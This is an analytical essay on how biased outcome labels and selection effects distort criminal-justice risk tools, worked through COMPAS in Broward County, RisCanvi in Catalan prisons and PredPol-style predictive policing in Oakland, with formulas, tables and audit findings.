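Both sets of figures are correct for the file, and simple algebra connects them. Let p be a group's rearrest rate, v the share of people with medium or high scores who have a new arrest, and m the share of rearrested people who had low scores. The share of people without a new arrest who nevertheless had a medium or high score is then

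p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The false alarm rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. In ProPublica's file, the share of defendants who were rearrested (p) was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If p differs between groups, an imperfect score cannot have the same false alarm rate, the same share of flagged defendants who were rearrested (v) and the same share of rearrested defendants who were not flagged (m) in both. Which measure a court should care about most is a question of values. Both sides calculated all of these quantities from arrests, which are only a proxy label for crimes.

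### What a new arrest measures

Suppose that nobody commits more than one new offence and that police make no wrongful arrests. Then

P(rearrest) = P(reoffence) × P(arrest | reoffence)

In each of two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people, 40% reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, so 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second have a new arrest. If a risk score were perfectly calibrated to arrests, it would be 20% for the first group and 10% for the second. A court that supervised everyone with a score above 15% would supervise all of the first group and none of the second.

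An audit of the score's mistakes might not reveal this, because the auditor would also use arrests to identify mistakes. Of the 800 people in the first group with no new arrest, 200 (a quarter) did reoffend, as did 300 of the 900 (a third) in the second group. The auditor would wrongly count a high score for any of these reoffenders as a false alarm.

Dividing each group's score by its chance of arrest would recover the true 40%, but court records do not contain that chance. On the same simple assumptions, Black and white defendants in Broward County could have reoffended equally often if police caught Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white ones. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) shows how to calculate how large such a gap would have to be to overturn a finding about fairness. In one example, which used data from a sentencing commission, a small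 gap in the chance of arrest could account for all of the observed miscalibration. The researchers also reanalysed the COMPAS data and found that the racial disparities could be worse when measured against offending rather than arrest, even if both groups offended at the same rate. Their method assumes little about who gets caught, so it produces wide ranges, and narrowing them requires evidence about policing.

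### Violent crime, drugs and drink-driving

Many researchers prefer to check risk scores against arrests for violent crime only, because police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent offence, and because the racial mix of offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix of people arrested. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this view on police records of incidents with one victim and one offender in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. The records included about 596,000 aggravated assaults and 101,000 robberies. Within a given state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for rape and murder, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery.

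Most of this difference came from lower arrest rates in places where a larger share of offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who have long experienced discriminatory policing may cooperate less with police. In either case, arrests would understate violent offending by Black people relative to white people.

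Police records leave out crimes that nobody reported. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) accounts for these crimes using a national survey in which people describe crimes they have experienced and say whether the police knew. The paper uses their answers to estimate the chance that a given kind of incident reaches the police. If that chance is 50%, each recorded incident of that kind counts as two.

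| | Arrests per reported crime: Black offenders | White offenders | Arrests per crime, reported or not: Black offenders | White offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offences | 22% | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 17% | 33% | 9% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 40% | 56% | 25% | 34% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 50% | 18% | 22% |
| All four | 37% | 49% | 17% | 21% |

The overall rates of 17% and 21% have standard errors of 5 and 7 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. When Fogliato and colleagues compared crimes with similar characteristics, such as the victim's injuries and relationship to the offender, the racial difference in arrests was close to zero for every crime except robbery. For robbery, the odds of arrest were 23% higher for white offenders. But the model was not stable. For assaults, white offenders were more likely to be arrested only when the victim was Black.

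The chance that an offence leads to an arrest varies more by type of crime than by the offender's race. About one sex offence in 20 leads to an arrest, compared with a quarter to a third of aggravated assaults. A score trained on rearrest will therefore badly underestimate the risk from people who commit sex offences, whatever their race.

The evidence on violent crime covers only part of what COMPAS predicts. ProPublica's general measure of recidivism included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, and police discover many lesser offences only if they are looking. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey of self-reported drug use, drug selling and drink-driving. Among men who admitted these offences, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than white men to have been arrested. So the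 bias in a rearrest label can run in opposite directions for different crimes. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes this bias as very difficult to measure and highly dependent on the place and type of crime. No study cited here has measured it for Broward County.

### How unequal enforcement passes through a risk score

Enforcement affects a score's inputs as well as its label, because most scores count past arrests or convictions. Zilka and colleagues estimated this effect with a simulation. They could not include COMPAS because its formula is secret, so they used arrest histories from Harris County, Texas, and four scores with published formulas.

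1. They calculated the four scores for 10,000 people, then compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records.
2. They estimated the total number of crimes of each type in each demographic group by dividing arrests by the arrest rate from national surveys. With 20 arrests and an arrest rate of 10%, for example, there would be 200 crimes, of which 180 led to no arrest.
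3. They distributed these hidden crimes at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests for the same type of crime.
4. They compared Black and white people again, this time matching them on all their crimes, real and simulated.

The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded white people's, as a percentage of each score's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
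|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale (UK) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Developers often defend a score by showing that people with the same arrest record get the same result regardless of race. That comparison reveals little when police catch one group more often, as the first column shows.

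The second column is less certain. It comes from a version of the simulation that attributes all of the estimated crimes to people who already had an arrest record, which surely overstates their share. When Zilka and colleagues estimated that share, the gaps were slightly smaller. They also had to apply national arrest rates to one Texas county, and they had no public data on how closely a person's hidden crimes track their arrests. The gap between Black and white people persisted under the alternatives they tried. The gap for Hispanic people did not consistently grow, but the survey of victims had too few Hispanic offenders to provide separate arrest rates.

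*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that heavier policing of one group can also make a warning less reliable for that group. In an invented example, 3% of people in each of two groups will commit a violent offence, and a score flags anyone with enough of ten recorded risk markers, such as prior arrests. Among people who will not offend, each marker appears for 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed group. Future offenders are assumed to have the same markers in both groups, so the score flags 62.4% of them in each. It wrongly flags 1.1% of non-offenders in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed group. As a result, 64% of flags are correct in the less policed group, compared with 11% in the more policed group. The assumption about future offenders is a strong one, since heavier policing would add to their records too. When Pollanen relaxed it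 somewhat, the gap in the share of correct flags fell from sixfold to about fivefold.

### The two-year cutoff

ProPublica's file has another fault, unrelated to policing. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates on which people in the file received their scores. The reporters collected criminal records up to April 1, 2016, so they could follow a person for two years only if that person was scored on or before April 1, 2014. The file nevertheless contains 998 people scored after that date, all of them recidivists.

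ProPublica's reporters kept anyone they could observe for two years, and also anyone with a new arrest within two years. Someone scored in October 2014 could not be observed for two years, so they were included if they were arrested again in 2015 but left out if they had no new arrest. This is an unusually pure form of selection bias, because for people with late score dates, inclusion depended entirely on the outcome. ProPublica seems not to have noticed, since its *Technical Response to Northpointe* maintains that the main regression included only people with two years of data.

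Removing the 998 people lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The original file had 44% more two-year recidivists than it should have had. Barenstein recalculated the results by race.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in file | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
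| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds when the mistake is corrected. The false alarm rate depends only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake added no one to that group. The share of recidivists with low scores barely changes, because 62% of the 998 extra people had medium or high scores, compared with 63% of the other recidivists.

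Correcting the data does change the figures that depend on how common rearrest is. *Machine Bias* reported that 61% of the people whom COMPAS deemed likely to reoffend had a new arrest, and the corrected figure is 52%. Northpointe analysed the same faulty file, so the figures in its defence change too. Among defendants with medium or high scores, the racial gap in the share with a new arrest grows from about 4 percentage points to 6. The gap is still fairly small, and the share is still higher for Black defendants.

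The mistake also made COMPAS look more useful than it was. COMPAS classified about 65% of people correctly in the original file and 66% in the corrected one. But a rule that predicted no new arrest for anybody would be right 55% of the time in the original file and 64% in the corrected one, so the score's advantage over that rule shrinks from about ten percentage points to two. Accuracy is a crude measure, because it treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, and COMPAS still ranks people by risk better than chance.

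Barenstein thinks Northpointe is unlikely to have made a similar mistake when it developed COMPAS using its own data. The error matters mainly for the many researchers who used ProPublica's dataset.

### Research that still uses the file

Seven years after Barenstein's paper, researchers still use versions of the file with too many recidivists. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests a method on 5,278 Black and white defendants chosen with ProPublica's filters. Recidivists make up 47.1% of its test population, compared with about 38% of the same two groups in Barenstein's corrected file. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), on combining human and machine judgements, uses 1,000 cases from the 7,214-person file, with a rearrest rate of 47%. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses COMPAS data to test programs that language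 models write.

The cutoff fault affects some results from the file more than others. Pollanen used ProPublica's data on violent recidivism, which have the same fault, and found that COMPAS flagged 39.6% of violent recidivists and 9.2% of other people. The ratio of these rates, about 4.3, should be fairly reliable if the wrongly included recidivists had typical scores, as they did in the general file. Pollanen's figure that 47% of flags were correct is less reliable, because it depends on the file's violent recidivism rate of 17.3%, which the fault inflates. The paper's main conclusion does not depend on that rate. At a ratio of 4.3, if 3% of defendants were later rearrested for a violent offense, only about 12% of flags would be correct.

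In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use ProPublica's data to answer critics who say that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate and so endanger the public. They argue that if rearrest is a biased measure of crime, a constraint that makes predictions of rearrest less accurate need not make predictions of crime less accurate. The logic is sound, but the data cannot show that a constrained score would predict crime better, because they include no record of crimes without arrests. For violent offences, where arrests may understate offending by Black people, a constraint that lowers their scores could make predictions worse. The article also mistakenly calls ProPublica's file the COMPAS training dataset. Models trained on that file can show how such methods behave, but not how Northpointe's own data shaped the COMPAS score.

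Coston used the file to test whether COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts things it should not be measuring. Coston adjusted the score separately to fit each outcome, then compared the prediction errors. The test did not establish that the score predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25. For whether a defendant was Black, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold. Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive. Even a pass would not have shown that rearrest is a good measure of crime.

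*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, credits the file with drawing attention to the subject and capturing real aspects of COMPAS and the Broward courts. It also reports advice against using the file to demonstrate new methods, since results taken out of context can mislead the debate about criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) does use the data in its experiments, but only to compare a new method with an older one tested on the same file, and it warns that the file contains no reliable ground truth. That use is reasonable, and with the late dates removed, the file can also support an audit of how COMPAS scores related to new arrests in one county in 2013 and 2014. It cannot support claims about who committed crimes, or about defendants who stayed in jail and had no opportunity to reoffend. Researchers who want to correct for those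 defendants' missing outcomes must first guess who they are, because the file does not clearly indicate who was detained before trial.

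## RisCanvi in Catalonia: a score learned only from people who went to prison

Prisons in Catalonia, a self-governing region of Spain, have used a risk assessment system called RisCanvi for more than 15 years. It counts people as reoffenders only if they return to prison under a new sentence, not if they are just rearrested. Antonio Andrés Pueyo and a team at the University of Barcelona started work on it in 2009 at the Catalan government's request, according to Desmarais (2024) in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*.

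The full version of RisCanvi has 43 risk factors. Twenty are static factors, which a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first offence, and 23 are dynamic, such as level of education (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). The software rates each prisoner as low, medium or high risk. Prison psychologists, social workers and lawyers use the rating in evaluations that judges consider when a prisoner applies for parole. The rating also informs how strict a prisoner's regime is and how staff design rehabilitation programmes.

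RisCanvi separately rates five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of a sentence, violent reoffending and reoffending of any kind. According to an external audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), experts chose the weights for three of these ratings in 2010. The other two, including the rating for reoffending of any kind, come from logistic regressions that developers fitted to past cases in 2017. The auditors found no record of which data the developers used.

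### A label that takes years to build

Released prisoners count as reoffenders if they commit a crime within five years of release and go back to prison to serve a sentence for it. A return to prison does not by itself prove that someone reoffended, because courts are slow. Someone who leaves prison in 2014 might return in 2016 for a fraud committed in 2011. Staff have to check the dates and verdict in every case, which takes time and leads to mistakes. They don't do these checks regularly, so RisCanvi often lacks recent training data.

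Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the legal rules. Researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice checked samples of its labels and explained the errors, and the two revised the program until the labels matched. The program then reproduced the correct labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. The resulting dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data. In the new dataset, 39% of releases ended in a return to prison.

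A person can be a reoffender under one definition and not under another. Dribia Data Research counted people as reoffenders if they returned to prison or received a community sentence for a new crime. The department's file also had a variable for any new court case, which could serve as another definition.

### Who is missing

A conviction is better evidence of a crime than an arrest, but it depends on more decisions by police, prosecutors and courts.

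| Step | Who is missing or mislabelled |
|---|---|
| Offence to arrest | Offenders whom the police never identify |
| Arrest to conviction | People whose cases collapse or whom a court acquits, including some who are guilty |
| Conviction to prison | People who receive a fine, a suspended sentence or a community sentence |
| Prison to release | People still serving their sentences |
| Release to new sentence | Reoffenders who avoid prison, whom the data count as successes |

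The chance of passing each step can differ between groups. In Crític's interview *Gemma Ubasart* (2026), a former Catalan justice minister says that foreigners in Catalonia go to prison more easily and for smaller offences. If so, the label is affected too, because a foreigner who commits a minor crime after release may return to prison, while a Spaniard who does the same may get a fine and count as a success. In Singh and Castillo's data, 42% of foreigners returned, compared with 37% of Spanish nationals, but we can't tell from prison records how much of that gap is due to the courts. Women made up less than 4% of releases and returned more often than men (47% against 38%). They may really be more likely to reoffend, or courts may imprison only women who were already at high risk.

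The data contain no outcomes for people who never went to prison, so they can't show whether prison raised or lowered anyone's risk. If 39% of released prisoners return, the rate without prison might have been 30% or 50%. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar people who were not imprisoned, for example because a more lenient judge heard their case.

The risk of people still in prison is also unknown. Castaño (2026) reports in *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%* that Catalan prisons held 9,583 people in September 2026. Long-term prisoners make up a larger share of this population than of the people released each year. Suppose a prison admits 100 people a year for one-year terms and 10 a year for ten-year terms. Once its population is stable, it holds 100 people serving each term, but only 10 of the 110 people it releases each year have served ten years. A model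 trained on the people released would learn mostly from short-term prisoners, then rate a population in which half are serving long terms.

The department's outcome file also omits crimes that prisoners committed on temporary leave or parole, even though RisCanvi helps decide who gets parole. Dribia Data Research learned that data on these crimes was technically hard to collect.

Even inside prison, many people lack a current rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Some had not yet been assessed, and others had assessments that had expired after six months.

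### How selection into prison distorts a pattern

Selection can also create false patterns among the people who do appear in the data. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 convicted people, 20% have a long criminal record and, independently, 20% have committed a serious offence. Courts in this example imprison anyone with either trait.

| | Grave offence | No grave offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
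| Long record | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No long record | 160 | 640 | 800 |

Courts imprison 360 people and leave the 640 with neither trait in the community. Of the 200 prisoners with long records, 40 (20%) committed a grave offence. All 160 of the other prisoners did, because someone without a long record could only be imprisoned for a grave offence. The two traits are unrelated among all 1,000 people, but in the prison data a long record appears to make a grave offence less likely, which statisticians call collider bias.

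Now suppose that 50% of people who committed a grave offence will reoffend, as will 10% of everyone else, whatever their record. Among prisoners with long records, the rate is 18% (36 of 200). Among the other prisoners, it is 50%. A model whose only input was the length of the record would learn those two rates. If a court then used the model for the 640 people in the community, it would estimate each person's risk at 50%, when the true risk is 10%.

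Adding the gravity of the offence to the model would correct its estimates for prisoners. It would estimate 50% for grave offenders and 10% for the rest, and the record would have no effect. Real selection is less extreme, since some people with neither trait go to prison and some with one trait do not. But leaving out any factor that makes prison more likely can still distort the weights of the others.

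### What the audits found

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that an official confirmed nobody had externally audited RisCanvi in its first eleven years. The department later commissioned an audit from Dribia Data Research, which took people released in 2015, calculated the rating the current formula would have given them, and compared it with their behaviour up to 2020. For reoffending of any kind, the full version ranked a person who reoffended above one who did not about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It rated only 19% of the people who reoffended as high risk, along with 6% of those who did not.

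The high rating missed 81% of reoffenders. Much of this comes from where officials set the cutoff, since reoffenders rated medium risk count as missed. Andrés Pueyo told Desmarais that those in charge can move the cutoffs to trade one kind of error for the other. The auditors concluded that no cutoff would do well on every measure, and advised the department to have experts review the cutoffs.

The audit reported no serious discriminatory bias in the full version, but its detailed results are more mixed. It treated a ratio of error rates between two groups as a sign of bias if the ratio fell outside 0.8 to 1.2. Among prisoners who went on to reoffend, a shorter, ten-factor screening version missed foreigners 1.9 times as often as Spaniards. The full version wrongly gave foreigners a high rating 0.56 times as often as Spaniards. Both differences favour foreign prisoners, because a low rating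 is better for them.

Gemma Galdón, founder of the auditing company Eticas, told El Periódico (2021) that RisCanvi might overestimate the danger from prisoners with disadvantaged backgrounds and so help keep them in prison. Parts of the later audit give this some support. Prisoners serving time for property crimes received more false high ratings than others. In the screening version, a lack of money adds two points to the score for violence in prison, and five points mean high risk.

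Eticas then did its own adversarial audit, without the owner's cooperation. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and analysed public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. Desmarais reports that the audit found "substantial deficiencies" in reliability, and that Andrés Pueyo replied that the algorithm has changed substantially since 2015. His objection to an audit of old ratings is fair, but it doesn't account for the missed reoffenders. The department's own auditors used the newer formula, and Singh and Castillo tested the current model on people released in 2019 and found that it missed 84% of those who returned to prison.

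The department did not answer Desmarais before publication. In February 2025 it told Ara that the audit it commissioned had found a "robust predictive capacity" comparable to that of similar tools abroad. It also gave a success rate of 75% to 80% and said it planned to recalibrate the algorithm that year. The comparison is roughly right, since the audit puts COMPAS at about 70% on the same ranking measure. The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because about 71% of people released in 2019 did not return to prison. A rule that rated everyone as safe would have been right for that 71%, while RisCanvi was right 71.5% of the time.

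### Equally accurate models that disagree

Singh and Castillo also examined whether a prisoner's rating depends on which of many equally good models the department adopts. They built scoring rules that give whole-number points for each factor and in which a worse answer can never lower the score. They fitted the rules to data on people released earlier and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. In each of ten runs, they looked for rules whose error was within one percentage point of the best rule in that run. From these they kept the rules with the smallest differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, which left 78 rules.

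On average, two of these rules made the same prediction for 91% of people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, so for the other 30%, or about 560 people, two rules disagreed roughly three times in ten on average. Most of these people had scores close to the cutoff.

The rules could have disagreed much more. The paper derives a formula for the worst case, in which mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over everyone. By that formula, 78 rules that were each wrong about 35% of people could have agreed as little as 54% of the time. The actual rules often gave very different points to the same factor, but they were mostly wrong about the same people.

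For the contested cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 rules produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the test year, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of people who did not return and missed 31% of those who did. RisCanvi wrongly flagged 5% and missed 84%. Singh and Castillo accept that resolving doubt in the prisoner's favour reduces public safety, because it misses some people whom a single rule would have flagged.

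The training data may partly explain why the policy works. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the researchers included the 1,958 people who had returned to prison before 2019 and left out everyone else, because nobody could yet know who would stay out for five years. Inclusion depended on the outcome, as it did for the late cases in ProPublica's COMPAS file. Reoffenders therefore make up about 55% of the training cases, compared with 29% of the test cases. The researchers' basic scoring rules, before the search for fairer ones, wrongly flagged 26% of non-returners in the training data and 43% in the test data. We would expect this if the rules learned to associate recent releases with reoffending, a bias that taking the lowest score would offset. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the missing cases but point out that any developer who wants to use recent data faces the same problem. They also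 found that leaving out the later years made the rules less accurate.

All 78 rules were learned from data on released prisoners, so they would share any distortion from selection into prison. Their agreement therefore does not show that they are accurate for people outside the data.

### Using the score on people serving community sentences

A probation service might use such a score for people whom courts punished without prison. As with bail data, this would be sound only if the courts had selected people for prison using recorded factors alone and there was overlap. In the example of 1,000 people, adding the seriousness of the offence to the data would cover every factor the courts had used, but there would still be no overlap for the 640 people with neither trait, because none of them went to prison.

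Some of RisCanvi's factors, such as conflicts with other inmates and uninterrupted time in prison, don't apply to someone who has never been in prison. If prison changes people's risk, a score trained on former prisoners also includes that change. Courts may also be more reluctant to send someone to prison for the first time than to send them back, so the same new crime could count as reoffending for a former prisoner but not for someone on a community sentence.

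The service could test the score by rating a sample of people at the start of their community sentences and following them for five years. If the score ranked them well but predicted too many or too few returns, the service would only need to recalibrate it. If the score ranked them poorly, the service would need a new model. Singh and Castillo did not run such a test, and neither of the two audits included one.

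RisCanvi's measured accuracy has fallen even among Catalan prisoners. When its designers tested the full score for violent reoffending in 2010, it ranked people correctly 80% of the time. The figure was 69% in a 2017 review and 68% in the audit by Dribia Data Research. The auditors suspect the first figure was too high because the designers had tested the score on the data they used to build it. Reoffending patterns may also have changed.

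There is little evidence from other tools. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of complex models that predict violence. Only three tested a model on outside data, such as people from another site or a later period, and one of those reported that its models generalized poorly. Only eight of the 38 reported calibration. The review left out simple scoring formulas like RisCanvi's, which may generalize better because they are less able to fit the quirks of one prison population.

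## Oakland: drug-crime records and the patrol feedback loop

Courts and prisons use risk scores to rank people. Some police departments use them to rank places, to guide where officers spend their spare patrol time. These scores come from police records, and a place may have few recorded crimes because little happens there or because officers rarely visit. If officers patrol the places with high scores, their patrols affect the next set of records. The best-known study of this feedback loop used drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and the algorithm behind PredPol, a forecasting product that began as a research project at the University of California, Los Angeles.

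### How PredPol's algorithm works

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the algorithm, which uses a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It divides a city into squares 150 metres wide. In square n, the predicted rate of crime at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μₙ is constant, and it is high in squares with many recorded crimes over the past year. The sum covers all earlier recorded crimes in the square, and tᵢ is the time of each one. Each of these crimes raises the rate by θω, where θ is the average number of follow-up crimes per crime and ω determines how quickly the increase fades. The sum accounts for repeat offending, such as a burglar returning to the same street.

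Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A crime today raises the rate to 0.05. If no other crime follows, the rate falls to 0.031 after ten days and 0.021 after thirty.

The records don't show which crimes are follow-ups, so the software estimates this along with the parameters. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω, and calculates from them the chance that each crime is background or followed from a particular earlier crime. In the example, a second crime on day ten would have a 64% chance of being background (0.02 out of 0.031) and a 36% chance of being a follow-up. The software then updates the parameters to match those chances, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. In field trials in Los Angeles, it did this every morning with the previous 365 days of records, and officers received a map of the 20 squares with the highest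 rates. The map changed slowly. In one police division, 97% of a day's squares appeared again the next day, and 62% thirty days later.

The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, not residents' race or income. But λ is a rate of *recorded* crime. Like a score trained on arrests, it makes a place look more dangerous if police record a larger share of the offences there.

### Drug records and drug use in Oakland

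To measure this kind of distortion, researchers need evidence about crime that does not come from the police. For most crimes, no such evidence exists at the neighbourhood level. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug crime because an American health survey asks people about their drug use. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, an invented set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. They then compared these estimates with the police department's drug-crime records for 2010.

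Drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. By contrast, the estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, so the number of users in a square depended mainly on its population.

Lum and Isaac then ran the PredPol algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent patrols to each square. It mostly chose squares that the records already over-represented. Patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all these groups. They would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

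The imagined patrols in that simulation did not feed back into the records, so it shows only that the forecasts reproduce the pattern in the data. In another run, Lum and Isaac assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them. They added the extra crimes to the records, which the algorithm used for its later forecasts. Over the year, the gap between the predicted rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere increasingly exceeded the gap in the run without feedback.

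The 20% figure was an assumption, and it limits how large the distortion can become. Each day's extra crimes are a fifth of those originally recorded in the square, so even a square that the algorithm chose every day would have only about 20% more recorded crimes than in the original data. The distortion could grow without limit only if police found more crime in a place each time they increased their visits there.

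### What the Oakland simulation can establish

Oakland police never used these forecasts to direct patrols. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, Tim Birch, the police department's head of research and planning, persuaded the mayor to set aside $150,000 for PredPol in January 2015. Birch withdrew the request that April, partly because residents could easily see the software as another form of racial profiling. The city council voted unanimously in January 2021 to ban predictive policing technology, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The study therefore shows what the algorithm does with Oakland's records, but not how officers would have responded to its maps.

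The survey estimates are also only a substitute for the true figures, though Lum and Isaac give good reasons to trust them more than arrests. The survey is designed to represent the population, and the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics has used it as a more representative measure of drug use than police reports. Some people hide their drug use from health researchers, but they have much more reason to hide it from the police. But the survey is national, so a map that applies its rates to local residents will tend to look uniform, because it misses anything peculiar to one neighbourhood.

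Some critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, citing research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors, at home or at social gatherings, and pointing out that about 65% of the incidents in the Oakland data were for possession. About a third were for other offences such as selling, which Lum accepts is less likely to happen near a person's home. A neighbourhood with a street drug market could therefore have many drug offences but no more users than anywhere else. This may explain some of the gap between the maps, but dealing would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference.

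The run with feedback does not depend on the survey, as HRDAG also notes. Even if Oakland's records had started as a perfect sample of drug crime, discovering extra crimes in the targeted squares would have made them unrepresentative.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple mathematical model to work out where such a loop ends. It distinguishes discovered incidents, crimes that officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, crimes that residents report to the police, for example by calling 911. Patrols directly affect only the number of discovered incidents.

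In the simplest version of the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and the records contain only discovered incidents. An urn represents these records, with one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with its district.

1. Each day, draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district on its label.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, return the ball to the urn and add another with the same label.
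3. If the officer finds nothing, just return the ball.

The share of A balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. Ensign and colleagues assume the goal is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

Suppose that a visit to either district has a 10% chance of turning up a crime, so the right split is 50–50. If the urn starts with 60 A balls and 40 B balls, the officer spends about 60% of days in A and makes about 60% of discoveries there. The new records match the old ones, so nothing moves A's share back towards 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, with the starting numbers of balls as its parameters. With 60 and 40 balls, it will probably end up between 50% and 70%. With one ball of each kind, every split is equally likely, including one that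 sends nearly all patrols to A. An officer who follows the urn may never learn that the districts are the same, which choosing by coin flip each morning would eventually reveal.

A small difference in crime leads to a more extreme result. Let the chance of finding a crime be 10% in A and 11% in B, so that A should get 47.6% of patrols. If s is A's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is for A is

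0.10s / (0.10s + 0.11(1 − s))

When s is 50%, 47.6% of new balls are for A. Once A's share has fallen to 47.6%, A also gets fewer visits, and only 45.2% of new balls are for A. The formula gives a number below s whenever s is between 0 and 100%, so A's share keeps drifting downwards. In the limit, all patrols go to B, even if A starts with most of the balls.

But the urn can take an extremely long time to approach this limit. If it starts with 100 balls for each district and follows its average path, B's share reaches 60% only after about 14,000 more discoveries, which would take more than 350 years at one visit a day. The shift would be faster with a whole police force, which makes many more visits, or with a larger difference in crime between the districts. Discarding old records, as PredPol does after a year, also speeds up the loop, because new discoveries then make up more of the file.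 The 10% and 11% example proves that the urn does not learn the right answer, but it gives little indication of how wrong a real forecast would be after a few years.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the urn model with Lum and Isaac's figures, adding a 1% chance each day that each ball would disappear. They compared the part of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents to the part with the second most, and then to a part chosen at random.

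| | Recorded incidents at the start | Estimated drug crimes a day | Correct patrol share for the top area against this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top area | 609 | 3.69 | |
| Second area | 379 | 2.82 | 56.7% |
| Random area | 7 | 2.36 | 61.0% |

Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in the top area as in the randomly chosen one, although the estimated number of drug crimes was about 1.6 times as high. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols that the urn model sent to the top area moved towards 100% in both comparisons.

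### Adding residents' reports

Police files usually also contain reported incidents. Residents of A can call the police on days when no officer is there, so A never disappears from the records completely. To include these calls, let w be the weight of reports in the data and 1 − w the weight of discoveries. Let the true crime rates be a in district A and b in district B, with a < b, and suppose that reports and discoveries both occur at those rates.

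The share of patrols going to A, x, stops changing when A's share of new records is also x:

x = [x(1 − w)a + wa] / [x(1 − w)a + (1 − x)(1 − w)b + w(a + b)]

The solution is easier to write with two abbreviations. Let p = a/(a + b), which is A's correct share, and let κ = w(a + b) / [(1 − w)(b − a)], which compares the volume of reports with the gap in discoveries. Then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − pκ]

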